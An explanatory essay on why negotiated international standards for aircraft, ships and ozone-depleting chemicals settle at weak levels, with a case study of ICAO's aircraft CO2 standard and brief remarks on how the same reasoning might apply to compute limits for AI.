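# How negotiated international standards get stuck at weak levels, and whether the same would happen to standards for AI

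## What a negotiated standard consists of

A negotiated standard is a technical requirement whose level is set by agreement between states. Such standards govern how loud a new airliner may be, how efficient the design of a new cargo ship must be, and how much of certain ozone-depleting chemicals a country may produce. Governments bargain over these levels because no regulator has authority over all the countries concerned.

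A common worry about such standards is that states start at a level everyone can accept, promise to revisit it, and then do so late, while factories keep making products that will stay in service for decades. The same worry would apply to artificial intelligence if states ever agreed to limit the computing power that goes into AI models, or what those models can do. No binding international standard of that kind appears to exist yet. Standards for aircraft and ships, and those in the ozone treaty, have a longer record.

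### Who sets the level

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation, with 193 member states. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, gives the power to adopt standards to a Council, which now has 36 member states. The Council acts on the advice of its Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP) when it sets standards for noise and emissions. As of September 2025, ICAO lists 34 states as members of CAEP and 20 observers, which include the trade bodies of the airlines and the aerospace manufacturers. Under its terms of reference, the committee considers technical feasibility, economic reasonableness and environmental benefit, so cost is part of the discussion of a standard's level from the start.

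*Overview of the Thirteenth Cycle of the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection*, by Lunter and Dickson, the committee's chairman and secretary, describes how CAEP works. The committee meets formally once every three years. Observers have no part in the final decision, and discussions stay confidential until the Council has approved the results. The committee compared 32 modelling scenarios before recommending tighter noise and CO2 limits in February 2025. A proposal that is not ready for one meeting usually has to wait for the next, and the next meeting is due in 2028.

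The Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, or 24 of its 36 members. Member states then have three months to register disapproval, and only a majority of them can stop the standard. On ICAO's chart of the procedure, a standard becomes effective about four months after adoption and applies about four months after that. ICAO says the process typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, though CAEP took six to develop the first aircraft CO2 standard.

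A state that does not want to follow a standard can notify ICAO of a "difference" between the standard and its own rules, but other states may refuse entry to aircraft that fall short of a standard of airworthiness or performance. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) set out how EU states should act on the latest amendments. The six EU states with seats on the ICAO Council were to support them, and all EU states were to register no disapproval and notify compliance. If EU law later deviated from the standards, they were to notify a difference. The decision describes the amendments as binding under international law, even though states can formally opt out in this way.

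Shipping has its own agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), with 176 member states. IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC) negotiates the rules on pollution from ships, most of which are in annexes to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL). Changing those rules means amending the treaty, and amending treaties used to be very slow. According to IMO's *Conventions*, an amendment to an early convention took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted it. Between 1966 and 1973, states adopted several amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

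IMO's remedy was "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object beforehand. For most of the technical annexes of the 1974 safety convention, blocking an amendment takes objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. MARPOL keeps the old procedure of explicit acceptance for its articles, which change only when two thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, accept. Tacit acceptance is the normal route for its annexes (acts.co.za, *Article 16 Amendments*). IMO has no power to enforce these conventions. Governments enforce them on ships that fly their own flag, and have limited powers over foreign ships in their ports.

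Under some treaties, which have no agency council, the parties adopt standards themselves. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls substances that deplete the ozone layer, decide at their meetings how fast to phase those substances out.

So the voting rules at ICAO and IMO give no single state a veto. If the agreed level still drifts towards what the most reluctant states will accept, the cause must be how delegates negotiate or what a dissatisfied state can do after losing a vote.

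### The choices inside a standard

Delegates who agree that ships should become more efficient still have to decide how to measure efficiency, how strict the standard should be, when it takes effect, which ships it covers, whether it applies in stages, how it will be reviewed and what happens by default.

The measure is the quantity that an inspector compares with the requirement. For new ships, IMO uses the Energy Efficiency Design Index (EEDI), which rates a ship's design per unit of transport capacity, such as one tonne carried one mile. ICAO's CO2 standard is based on the fuel an aircraft burns per unit of distance in cruise, averaged over three weights and adjusted for cabin size. A standard doesn't limit anything its measure leaves out. The EEDI applies to a ship's design, so an owner could meet it and then lose part of the saving by sailing faster, which the International Transport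 Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, considers possible.

Stringency is how demanding the requirement is. The EEDI takes the average ship of 1999 to 2009 as its baseline and requires new designs to be better by a given percentage. How hard that is to meet depends on what shipyards would have built anyway. By 2016, the Forum reports, 71% of container ships and 69% of general cargo ships in the new-build fleet already met the 30% improvement planned for 2025, compared with 26% of tankers and 13% of gas carriers. A requirement is weak if most of those it covers would meet it anyway, and on these figures the same 30% looks weak for container ships and demanding for gas carriers. Some owners may have ordered with the coming rule in mind, so the figures may overstate a little how many ships would have met the requirement without it. A product's margin is the percentage by which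 it does better or worse than the requirement.

Estimates of what the ship rules achieve show how much stringency matters. Early studies estimated that the rules would cut shipping's CO2 emissions by up to 23% by 2030. More recent estimates cited by the Forum put the reduction at around 3% compared with no regulation. The Forum says this is probably because the rules covered only new ships and because the market improved designs faster than the rules required.

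The dates in a standard cause more confusion than any other part of it. The ICAO Council adopted its latest noise and CO2 standards on 27 March 2026. According to ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*, they become effective on 3 August 2026 and apply from 1 January 2027. The new noise limits, which are tighter by six decibels for large aircraft and two for smaller ones, cover only designs from 2029 onwards, almost three years after the vote.

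A requirement's scope determines which products it covers. A new-type requirement covers designs submitted for certification for the first time, while an in-production requirement covers every newly built unit of a design already on sale. The first aircraft CO2 standard used both. International Airport Review's *ICAO Council adopts new CO2 emissions standard for aircraft* (2017) gives the start dates as 2020 for new designs and 2023 for designs in production, with production ending in 2028 for those that still fell short. Neither kind of requirement applies to aircraft that airlines already fly. Exempting what already exists is known as grandfathering. The Chicago Convention includes a form of it, under which a new airworthiness standard does not apply to aircraft types whose prototypes are submitted for certification within three years of its adoption.

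A standard can also apply to units already in use. In 2023 the IMO applied an efficiency index, the EEXI, to existing ships above 400 gross tonnes. Modelling by the International Council on Clean Transportation, which the Forum cites, estimated that despite its wide scope the index would cut the 2030 fleet's CO2 by only 0.8% to 1.6%, because many ships already sailed more slowly than a limit on engine power would force them to.

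Stages are steps in a dated series of increasingly strict requirements. The EEDI required no improvement over the baseline when it began in 2013, and the requirement rises to 30%. States can also tighten such a series after it is set. In 2019 IMO moved the start of the last stage from 2025 to 2022 and tightened it for five ship types, to as much as 50% for container ships.

A review clause obliges the parties to reconsider a requirement by a set date. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 76)* (2021) describes one example. IMO had to review by 1 January 2026 how well the EEXI and a yearly carbon-intensity rating for ships were working and, "if necessary", adopt further amendments. The clause did not oblige IMO to tighten the requirements, and because ships received their first ratings only in 2024, the reviewers had little experience to draw on.

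The default outcome is what happens if the parties meet and cannot agree. If the text already contains a next stage, that stage takes effect unless the parties agree to stop it, but if the text contains only a review clause, the old level stays. The old level also stays while a proposal has been drafted but not adopted, as is now the case in shipping. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework", which combines fuel standards that tighten over time with a charge on emissions. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed any mandatory carbon price, the EU and some Pacific states wanted one, and the talks ended without a deal on 4 December 2026, as The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reported. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* gives October 2027 as the new date for adoption. The rules would enter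 into force about 16 months later, so no ship will pay the charge before 2029. Tacit acceptance does not help here, because it only speeds up what happens after adoption.

### Three kinds of number

The number at the centre of a standard can do different jobs.

A minimum performance requirement sets how well a product must perform. Under the EEDI, for example, a shipyard must reach the required efficiency but may then build as many ships as it can sell. An upper limit on an aircraft's fuel burn per kilometre is also a minimum performance requirement, because it sets how efficient each aircraft must be without limiting how much airlines fly.

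A cap is a maximum that applies regardless of the product's quality. The Montreal Protocol, for example, limits how much of a listed substance a country may produce in a year.

A trigger threshold is a number above which duties begin, and crossing it is allowed. The draft Net-Zero Framework would apply to oceangoing ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). An owner could still order a ship of 6,000 gross tonnes, but it would come under the rules.

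For AI, the number most often discussed is training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

A number in FLOP could serve as a cap on training runs or as a trigger threshold, its role in existing laws such as the EU's AI Act. Technical progress affects minimum requirements, caps and trigger thresholds differently, so evidence that an efficiency requirement for ships became outdated does not by itself show that a FLOP number would become outdated in the same way.

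### The claim in five premises

The claim that negotiated standards get stuck at weak levels is a chain:

1. The first agreed level is a compromise, low enough for reluctant states to accept.
2. That level persists if the parties review it late, or review it and fail to agree.
3. Technology moves away from the level in the meantime.
4. What manufacturers build under the weak requirement stays in use, often for decades.
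5. The products in use, and the interests that form around them, make later tightening costlier or politically harder.

The last premise describes lock-in, where an early choice makes later change harder. Campaigners tend to assert all the premises at once. After the talks of December 2026, Fanny Devaux of the lobby group Transport & Environment told Reuters that more delays would "lock the global fleet into another 30 years of fossil fuels". This prediction combines the long life of ships, which is measurable, with the much less certain idea that existing ships prevent stricter rules later.

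Each premise can fail while the others hold. Stages fixed in advance can tighten a requirement without a new agreement, and a late review does less lasting damage where products wear out in a few years. A weak first standard might even make a stronger one easier to reach, because states can reuse its measure and procedure. The argument is therefore a hypothesis, and each premise has to be tested separately, first against the record of aircraft, ships and the ozone treaty, and then against what is known about AI. Any conclusion about a negotiated standard for AI has to rest largely on analogy.

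## Why the first agreed level tends to be low

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, Arild Underdal used the name "the law of the least ambitious programme" for the idea that the most reluctant state determines what a treaty can contain. He argued that where an agreement needs all the significant parties, and they judge a proposal only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...".

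Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), trace this law to three assumptions: every state that a decision will bind must consent to it, each state works out the likely consequences of a proposal and acts on them, and each state cares only about its own gains and losses. Under these assumptions, a state that expects to lose from a proposal will refuse it, and the others have to weaken the proposal until the most reluctant state is no worse off than it would be without an agreement.

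### Three states bargain over a level

Suppose three states negotiate how strict a standard should be, on a scale where 0 means no standard. State A prefers a level of 2, state B prefers 5 and state C prefers 9. Each state is worse off the further the agreed level is from its preferred level, in either direction. If the talks fail, the level is 0 for everyone.

Suppose states A, B and C prefer standards at levels 2, 5 and 9, and having no standard counts as level 0. Each state accepts a standard only if it is at least as close to the state's preferred level as having no standard is. A therefore accepts nothing above 4, B nothing above 10, and C nothing above 18. If all three must agree, the level cannot exceed 4, even though B and C want more.

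The law sets a ceiling, and the states may well agree on a level below it. All three prefer 2 to anything lower, so the result should lie between 2 and 4. If C can make a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for 4. If A can make one, it will offer 2, and the others will accept because they prefer 2 to no agreement.

Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of voting can matter too. Suppose delegates have two drafts, one at level 2 and one at level 3. If they vote on 3 first, A can veto it, knowing that B and C will then settle for 2. If they vote on 2 first, B or C can veto it, knowing that A will accept 3 rather than have no standard.

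The ceiling of 4 is low compared with what B and C want, but it is twice what A wanted. The example doesn't specify what manufacturers were going to build, so we can't tell whether 4 is also a weak requirement. The example also covers only a first agreement. Once a standard is in force, its level usually replaces 0 as the default outcome, which changes what each state can block.

### What would raise the ceiling

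With majority voting, B and C can outvote A and adopt any level up to 10, because B prefers all of those to no standard. If delegates are free to keep making counterproposals, they should end up at 5, since B and C would vote for 5 over anything lower, and A and B would vote for it over anything higher. If C controls the text and B can only accept or reject it, C can get 9.

For example, European Union member states were negotiating over catalytic converters for cars under a unanimity rule, and in the late 1980s the talks stalled over small cars. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the states were able to agree on an ambitious goal when majority voting replaced unanimity, although other factors helped.

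Under the formal rules of ICAO and IMO, A could not hold the standard at 4, because no single state has a veto. But delegates seldom outvote one another. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce a count by Breitmeier, Young and Zürn of decision rules in international environmental regimes. Unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal rules and 79% of the rules used in practice. For qualified majorities, such as two thirds, the figures were 22% and 8%. One likely reason is that an outvoted state can often stay outside the agreement or, at ICAO, give notice that its own rules differ from the standard, so the standard binds only the states willing to accept it.

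How much a state's absence matters depends on the state. In 1998 Underdal narrowed his law to "pivotal" parties, those whose absence would prevent an agreement. Even a superpower isn't always pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. For a product standard, the states hardest to do without are probably those that manufacture the product. B and C lose little by agreeing on a higher level without A if A has no shipyards, but they lose a great deal if it builds half the world's ships.

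Side payments make agreement more attractive to the reluctant state. Suppose each point of distance from a state's preferred level costs it one unit of money. Raising the level from 4 to 5 costs A one unit and is worth one unit each to B and C, so they can compensate A and still come out ahead. They would stop at 5, because each further point would cost A and B one unit each and be worth only one unit to C. If C cared three times as much as the others, it could afford to compensate them for a level of 9.

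The payment can go to the most reluctant state's allies instead of to that state. In the 1980s, European governments negotiated over pollution from large combustion plants, again under unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least ambitious member. The other governments compensated the states that had sided with it, which left the British government isolated, and it gave way.

Trade restrictions make refusing an agreement worse for a state. Suppose B and C would go ahead without A and restrict its trade, leaving A three units worse off. Staying outside would then leave A five units short of its ideal instead of two, so it would accept any level up to 7. The threat has to be credible, which is difficult because restrictions usually also hurt the states that impose them. Product standards have an advantage here because an airliner that other states can turn away is hard to sell.

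### Depth depends on enforcement

States may also keep the level low because they doubt that others will comply. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars who had found that states nearly always comply with treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs and his coauthors suspected that the record looked so good because most treaties require little of states. They point out that a school orchestra can lose most of its rehearsals and still make few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces.

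A treaty's depth is the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A standard can therefore set a limit that looks strict and still be shallow, if manufacturers would have met it anyway.

In one model, two states each charge a tariff of 100% when they do not cooperate. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. A deeper agreed cut increases the temptation to cheat faster than it increases the benefit of the treaty. A state keeps to the agreement if it expects the other to respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for long enough to wipe out the gain. With an interest rate of 5% per period, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. States that are unwilling to punish each other can therefore sustain only shallow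 agreements.

Downs and colleagues find many agreements that required little change from governments. The interim agreement of the first US-Soviet arms talks froze missile launchers at existing numbers. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues also cite the economists Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded that polluters were already prepared to make the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals set out in the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where cooperation deepened, governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the old rules, either side in a dispute could veto a panel's findings, whereas at the World Trade Organization the findings stand unless every member rejects them.

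This evidence is suggestive, but depth is hard to measure because it requires guessing what states would have done without the agreement. The treaties on nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War required large cuts and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, since the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons had disappeared. They may be right, but the same reply could explain away almost any counterexample. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have increased cooperation more than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

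The tariff model also fits some standards better than others. A government can raise a tariff at once, but a manufacturer has to get a new aircraft design certified before selling it, which makes cheating harder. If fear of cheating were the main obstacle, we would expect aircraft standards to be deeper than treaties that rely on each government's word.

### Governments that face elections

The theories so far treat each state as one person with fixed preferences. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, study governments that want to win the next election. They call a treaty "weak" if a country may or may not comply with it, which is different from the treaty having lenient requirements.

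In the working-paper version, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) model a home country whose pollution harms a foreign country. The two governments agree that the home country will stop polluting and set a sanction for failing to do so. They can also pay each other during the negotiations. Then the home country holds an election between a green party and a brown party, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction.

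As an invented example, suppose that compliance costs the green party 10, the median voter 20 and the brown party 30, because they value the environment differently. Each party complies if the sanction is at least as large as its cost. Both parties would comply with a sanction of 30 or more, and neither would comply with one below 10. In both cases the election makes no difference to compliance, so neither party gains votes from the treaty. With a sanction between those levels, only the green party would comply, and the treaty becomes an election issue.

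A green government will therefore choose a sanction of about 29. The brown party would still rather accept the sanction than comply, but the median voter would rather comply, at a cost of 20, and so has a reason to vote green. A brown government will choose a sanction of 10. The green party would still comply, but the median voter would rather accept the sanction and so has a reason to vote brown. If both parties value office highly enough, they choose treaties of this kind even when the two countries together would be better off with a treaty that everyone would obey, or with no treaty at all.

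Battaglini and Harstad predict that when governments can also choose how much to promise, they promise more than they would without an election ahead, partly to make up for the chance that a successor will not deliver. This would lead to an overambitious level and doubtful compliance, whereas Underdal would expect a modest level that states can accept. The treaty may achieve little in either case, but only the modest level is low in the sense of the first premise.

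The model seems best suited to promises that each government must carry out itself, such as national emission targets. Canada, for example, ratified the Kyoto Protocol and then reneged on it. The model fits aircraft and ship standards less well, because a manufacturer that wants to sell abroad has to meet them whichever party wins at home. The authors also test their theory on environmental treaties from the past 40 years, but they call the evidence preliminary in the working paper.

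### Manufacturers and their governments

The level a state prefers depends partly on what its delegates think meeting it will cost, and manufacturers know the most about that cost. They have a reason to overstate it, because a level that looks expensive is less likely to pass. At ICAO, their trade body is an observer on the environment committee and can argue about the cost there.

In the three-state example, manufacturers' exaggeration lowers the highest level A will accept by twice as much as it lowers the level A prefers. Suppose that with accurate figures A would prefer a level of 3 and accept anything up to 6. If manufacturers convince A that the right level is 2, it will accept nothing above 4.

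This argument from incentives is difficult to prove, because outsiders rarely have the figures to check it. The ship rules are at least compatible with it. Most new container ships met the 2025 requirement years early, which suggests that the negotiators underestimated what shipyards could do. But this could equally have happened if the market had improved faster than anyone, including the shipyards, expected. Manufacturers also have different interests. One with an unusually efficient product may gladly tell a regulator that a strict level is affordable, because its rivals will struggle to meet it.

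Governments also protect their own producers. If foreign manufacturers already meet a standard and domestic ones do not, adopting it will shift sales abroad. Downs and colleagues describe similar pressure in trade policy, where an industry facing a recession or a foreign competitor's technological breakthrough may offer political leaders more for protection than they would lose by angering voters. Leaders know they may face such pressure themselves, so they agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to allow an occasional one.

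The same leaders have reason to prefer a level that their own industry can meet, or dates that give it time to comply, like the 2028 cut-off in the aircraft CO2 standard. Protecting domestic industry can also push the level up, since a state whose manufacturers are ahead may want a strict standard because it hurts their competitors. C may prefer 9 for that reason. The level falls when the agreement cannot work without the states whose manufacturers are behind.

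### The case for starting low

A low standard may do more good than a strict one if it brings in states that would otherwise stay out. Suppose A, B and C build equal numbers of ships, and the benefit of a standard is its level multiplied by the number of states that apply it. A level of 4 in all three states gives a benefit of 12. B and C alone would need a level of 6 to match that, and a higher one if shipowners moved their orders to A.

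The opposite strategy is to keep reluctant states out. Downs and colleagues suggest this may be why many deeply cooperative agreements have few members, since a small group of committed states can set a high level and enforce it. They leave open whether states must choose between dealing aggressively with a problem and including many states.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later proposed a way to reduce the trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) starts from the observation that multilateral organisations tend to grow over time, and shows why founders might want to admit new members in sequence, according to the candidates' preferences. An organisation can then become broader while giving up less depth than if everyone had joined at the start. This assumes that the founders control admission and can tell which candidates want more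 cooperation.

In the example, B and C could start on their own and agree on a level of 7. A would join later if membership were worth at least three units to it, perhaps because it gave A access to their markets. If changing the level then required everyone's consent, A could not lower it alone. Had A taken part from the start, the level could not have exceeded 4. This strategy is hard to use inside ICAO or IMO, where nearly every state is already a member. A smaller group would have to start outside the agency, and it would need a large enough share of the market to make others want to join.

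A modest standard can also give governments time to set up measurement and inspection. This argument draws on the "managerial" view of Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who were among those Downs and his co-authors were answering. The Chayeses argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, states fail to comply because the text is unclear, they lack the means, or social and economic conditions have changed. The Chayeses recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. If they are right, even a low first standard is worth having, because governments can solve these practical problems before much is at stake.

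From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. IMO then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of the managerial view see this as a success for openness. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both probably mattered. But more than twenty years under the discharge limit had not produced effective enforcement, and compliance improved when IMO chose a different measure.

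A low level can also be the right one when nobody knows what a higher one would cost. Manufacturers may spend heavily trying to meet a demanding requirement and then find that they cannot supply the technology it needs. A low first level limits that risk, and experience with the standard can give regulators cost figures that do not come only from manufacturers. This justifies starting low only if states revisit the level once they know more.

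## How to tell whether a requirement is weak: the aircraft CO2 standard

It is hard to check whether most products would have met a requirement anyway, because nobody can observe what manufacturers would have built without it. ICAO's CO2 standard for new aircraft is a good test case because researchers have compared its limits with most of the jet airliners sold since the 1980s, a national regulator has forecast its effect on emissions, and ICAO has now tightened it for the first time.

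### Three tests of weakness

The average margin by which new products beat a limit is the easiest measure to calculate, but it can hide a wide spread. Suppose nine out of ten new aircraft are 10% better than a limit and the tenth is 10% worse. The average aircraft beats the limit by 8%, and nine of the ten already comply, but the limit could still end production of the tenth.

The technology lag is the number of years between the first sale of products that meet a requirement and the date the requirement becomes compulsory. A long lag shows that somebody could build such products, but not that every manufacturer could or what it would have cost them.

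The added effect is how much a requirement changes emissions compared with what would have happened without it. This measure comes closest to the definition of weakness, but it also depends most on assumptions, because forecasters have to guess how fast products would have improved under market pressure alone. Manufacturers who expect a rule may also improve their products before it applies, which makes the rule's effect look like ordinary progress.

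### How the standard measures efficiency

CAEP, ICAO's environment committee, settled on a measure in 2013, three years before it agreed on any limits. Arrowsmith and Windhoffer (2016), in *The CAEP/10 Recommendation on a New ICAO Aeroplane CO2 Emissions Standard*, describe how it works. Both were officials at aviation regulators, one European and one American. The measure starts from specific air range (SAR), the distance an aircraft flies in cruise on a given amount of fuel. Its inverse, 1/SAR, is the fuel burned per kilometre. Manufacturers average this over three typical weights and divide it by a measure of cabin floor area, the reference geometric factor (RGF), raised to the power 0.24:

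metric value = average of (1/SAR) ÷ RGF^0.24

A lower value is better. The floor-area factor mainly helps stretched versions of existing aircraft. For example, a hypothetical aircraft that burns 3 kg of fuel per kilometre and has 100 square metres of floor has a metric value of about 0.99. If the manufacturer lengthens the cabin to 120 square metres and fuel burn rises by 2%, the value falls to about 0.97. The longer aircraft burns more fuel but has room for more passengers, so it counts as slightly more efficient.

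Heavy aircraft burn more fuel per kilometre than light ones, so the limit rises with maximum take-off mass. The limit is more lenient for aircraft below 60 tonnes, because CAEP judged that makers of smaller aircraft have fewer fuel-saving technologies to choose from.

The margin by which an aircraft beats the CO2 limit depends partly on how the limit varies with weight. Zheng and Rutherford (2020) point out in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* that manufacturers get only partial credit for using lighter materials, because a lighter aircraft burns less fuel but also faces a stricter limit. Regional jets burn about 60% more fuel per passenger-kilometre than larger jets, yet many of them beat the limit comfortably because it is looser for aircraft under 60 tonnes. A large margin therefore doesn't prove that an aircraft is efficient, especially if it is a small one.

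### The compromise of 2016

CAEP considered ten possible limits, numbered from the most lenient to the strictest. According to Transport & Environment's *ICAO decides CO2 standard*, CAEP chose them so that none would need technology more advanced than what was already flying in 2016. Even the strictest limit would apply only years later, so the standard was certain to lag somewhat behind the technology in use by then.

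In February 2016 the committee recommended level 8.5 for large aircraft of new design and level 7 for aircraft already in production. The limit for new designs is about 4% stricter and covers designs that manufacturers submit for certification from 2020, or from 2023 for the smallest aircraft. For designs already in production, the limit applies between 2023 and 2028 only if a manufacturer modifies a design in a way that raises its emissions. From 2028, every newly built aircraft has to comply. Dan Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, told Runway Girl Network (2016) that the real requirements begin in 2028, when the models that fail will be out of production anyway.

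The United States wanted production of non-compliant aircraft to end in 2023. Eco-Business' *Airline manufacturers escape threat of big costs from new UN climate standards* draws on interviews with anonymous officials, who said that European negotiators led the push for a compromise that moved the date to 2028. European and Russian negotiators also argued successfully that the standard should not make the newest aircraft obsolete. The officials said that concern about the cost to industry drove the compromise. Designing and certifying a single new engine can cost billions of dollars.

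The later cut-off date seems to have lost more CO2 savings than the stricter level added. According to Transport & Environment's *A flying fairy tale*, the strictest option could have saved at most a billion tonnes of CO2 between 2020 and 2040, about 3% of aviation's emissions in that period. Europe's original position was level 6 with a cut-off in 2023, which the group calculates would have saved 12 percentage points more than the final combination of level 7 and a cut-off in 2028.

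Transport & Environment also says that the opening US proposal would have achieved 85% of the possible saving, that Europe's minimum was 45%, and that the final deal achieves less than 30%. If Europe had been the most reluctant party, the law of the least ambitious programme would predict a result no lower than Europe's minimum. The group suspects that the United States also wanted the later date, because Boeing had orders until 2027 for cargo and tanker versions of its old 767. It calls this speculation, and the officials' account points to Europe instead. But a government can ask for a strict level in public and still welcome a date that protects its own manufacturer.

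The committee's experts unanimously recommended the standard, according to Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders' *ACI commends ICAO on global agreement on CO2 standard for aircraft* (2016). The Council adopted it in March 2017.

Forecasts differed widely on how much the standard would cut emissions beyond what would have happened without it. The White House estimated that it would save up to 650 million tonnes of CO2 between 2020 and 2040. Transport & Environment objected that the estimate assumed manufacturers would upgrade older models years before they had to. In *New ICAO recommended standard for aircraft CO2 emissions is a missed opportunity*, ICCT director Drew Kodjak said the standard required a 4% cut in new aircraft's CO2 over 12 years, while market forces alone would probably deliver more than 10%. For new designs, Rutherford estimated that the standard required about a third of the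 technically feasible improvement.

The difference between 4% and 10% would tend to grow, because the limits stay the same while aircraft improve. Transport & Environment estimates that airlines' demand for aircraft that burn less fuel leads to an improvement of 0.5% to 1% a year. Even a limit that was demanding when states agreed on it would gradually lose its effect.

### The review due by 2019

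The 2016 announcement promised periodic reviews to make the standard stricter. Environmental Defense Fund's *UN agency's new efficiency standard takes first step on aircraft carbon emissions* reported that CAEP had called for a review to be finished by 2019. The group saw this as a chance to tighten the limit for aircraft already in production, which it considered the less ambitious part of the agreement.

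The committee met in Montreal in February 2019. The first outcome listed in ICAO's summary (2019) is a limit on fine particles from aircraft engines. ICAO's *Environment-related Standards and Guidance material* mentions 29 recommendations from the meeting, including amendments to the volume that contains the CO2 standard, but those amendments did not tighten the CO2 limits. ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) dates the committee's recent decisions on stringency to 2016 for CO2 and 2019 for particles.

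In 2019, a panel of independent experts agreed on goals for the best fuel efficiency that aircraft might reach by 2027 and 2037. Manufacturers do not have to meet these goals.

CAEP did not ask its working groups to prepare stricter CO2 limits until February 2022. They analysed CO2 and noise together, partly because a design change that reduces one can affect the other. The committee recommended new limits in February 2025, and the Council adopted them in March 2026. Work on these limits began three years after the deadline for the review that the committee had called for in 2016. If the committee carried out that review, the review left the limits unchanged.

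### What manufacturers built in the meantime

Zheng and Rutherford of the ICCT used a computer model of aircraft performance to compare new airliners with the limits, and found that the average aircraft delivered in 2016 already met the limit for 2028. By 2019 the average was 6% below it. Hameed and Rutherford (2025) updated the comparison in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* and found an average margin of 8% for 2024, based partly on projected deliveries for the last five months of the year.

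The update gives the 6% margin for 2019 deliveries in one place and for 2016 deliveries in another. The right year is 2019, because Zheng and Rutherford give 6% only for that year and say only that the average aircraft complied in 2016. The rate of improvement supports this. The average metric value fell by about 1.4% a year in the late 2010s, so a 6% margin in 2019 implies a margin of roughly 2% in 2016. The margin therefore grew by about four percentage points in those three years and by only two in the next five.

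Since 2020 the average metric value has fallen by only about 0.4% a year. If that continues until 2028, the total improvement since 2016 will be around 8%, somewhat less than the 10% that ICCT forecast in 2016. That would still be twice the 4% that ICCT estimated the standard required. The 4% estimate seems to conflict with the later finding that the average aircraft complied in 2016. Part of the explanation may be that the limit applies to each type, so the worst aircraft have to improve even when the average one passes.

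All these margins come from a model, and there are few certified values to check them against. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Aircraft environmental standards* reports that Airbus was the only manufacturer to have certified any in-production aircraft to the standard by the end of 2024. One of those aircraft, the A330-900, beats the 2028 limit by 9% to 10%, whereas Zheng and Rutherford's model estimated 15%. Estimates for a single aircraft type can therefore be off by several percentage points, although errors for different types may partly cancel in the average.

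The share of aircraft that do not meet the 2028 limit has also fallen, from about 10% of all aircraft delivered in 2019 to about 5% of passenger aircraft delivered in 2024. The figures are not quite comparable, because the second leaves out freighters, which tend to be older designs. For example, a Boeing 767 freighter delivered in 2024 was about 14% over the limit.

Zheng and Rutherford think these poor performers partly explain why the limit is so lenient. Every aircraft type has to pass on its own, so governments have a reason to set the limit with the worst aircraft on the market in mind. They suggest letting manufacturers average their results over all the aircraft they deliver in a year. In the ten-aircraft example, the manufacturer could then meet a limit 8% stricter and keep building the tenth aircraft, whereas testing each type separately would stop production of the tenth even at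 the existing limit.

In its two papers, ICCT estimates that the standard lags technology by a decade or more. Counting from when the average new aircraft met the limit, the lag is at least 12 years, from 2016 to 2028. The best designs met it earlier. The Boeing 787, in service since the early 2010s, beats the limit by 9% to 11%. The 787 is a better guide to the lag than the Embraer ERJ145, which benefits from the lenient limit for light aircraft. That regional jet, introduced in 1998, beats its limit by 16%, and counting from it would give a lag of 30 years.

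### A forecast of no added effect

ICAO's standards apply to manufacturers only once states put them into national law. The US Environmental Protection Agency did so in January 2021, with limits and dates equivalent to ICAO's. In *Control of Air Pollution From Airplanes and Airplane Engines* (2021), the agency said it was "not projecting emission reductions" from the rule.

The agency expected nearly all US-built aircraft to meet the 2028 limit even if ICAO had never set one. Airlines press manufacturers for aircraft that burn less fuel, and manufacturers spend heavily on research to build them. The agency expected manufacturers to modify the few types that did not comply, stop building them before 2028, or ask for an exemption. It described the standard as "technology following", meaning the limits reflect what existing aircraft can do.

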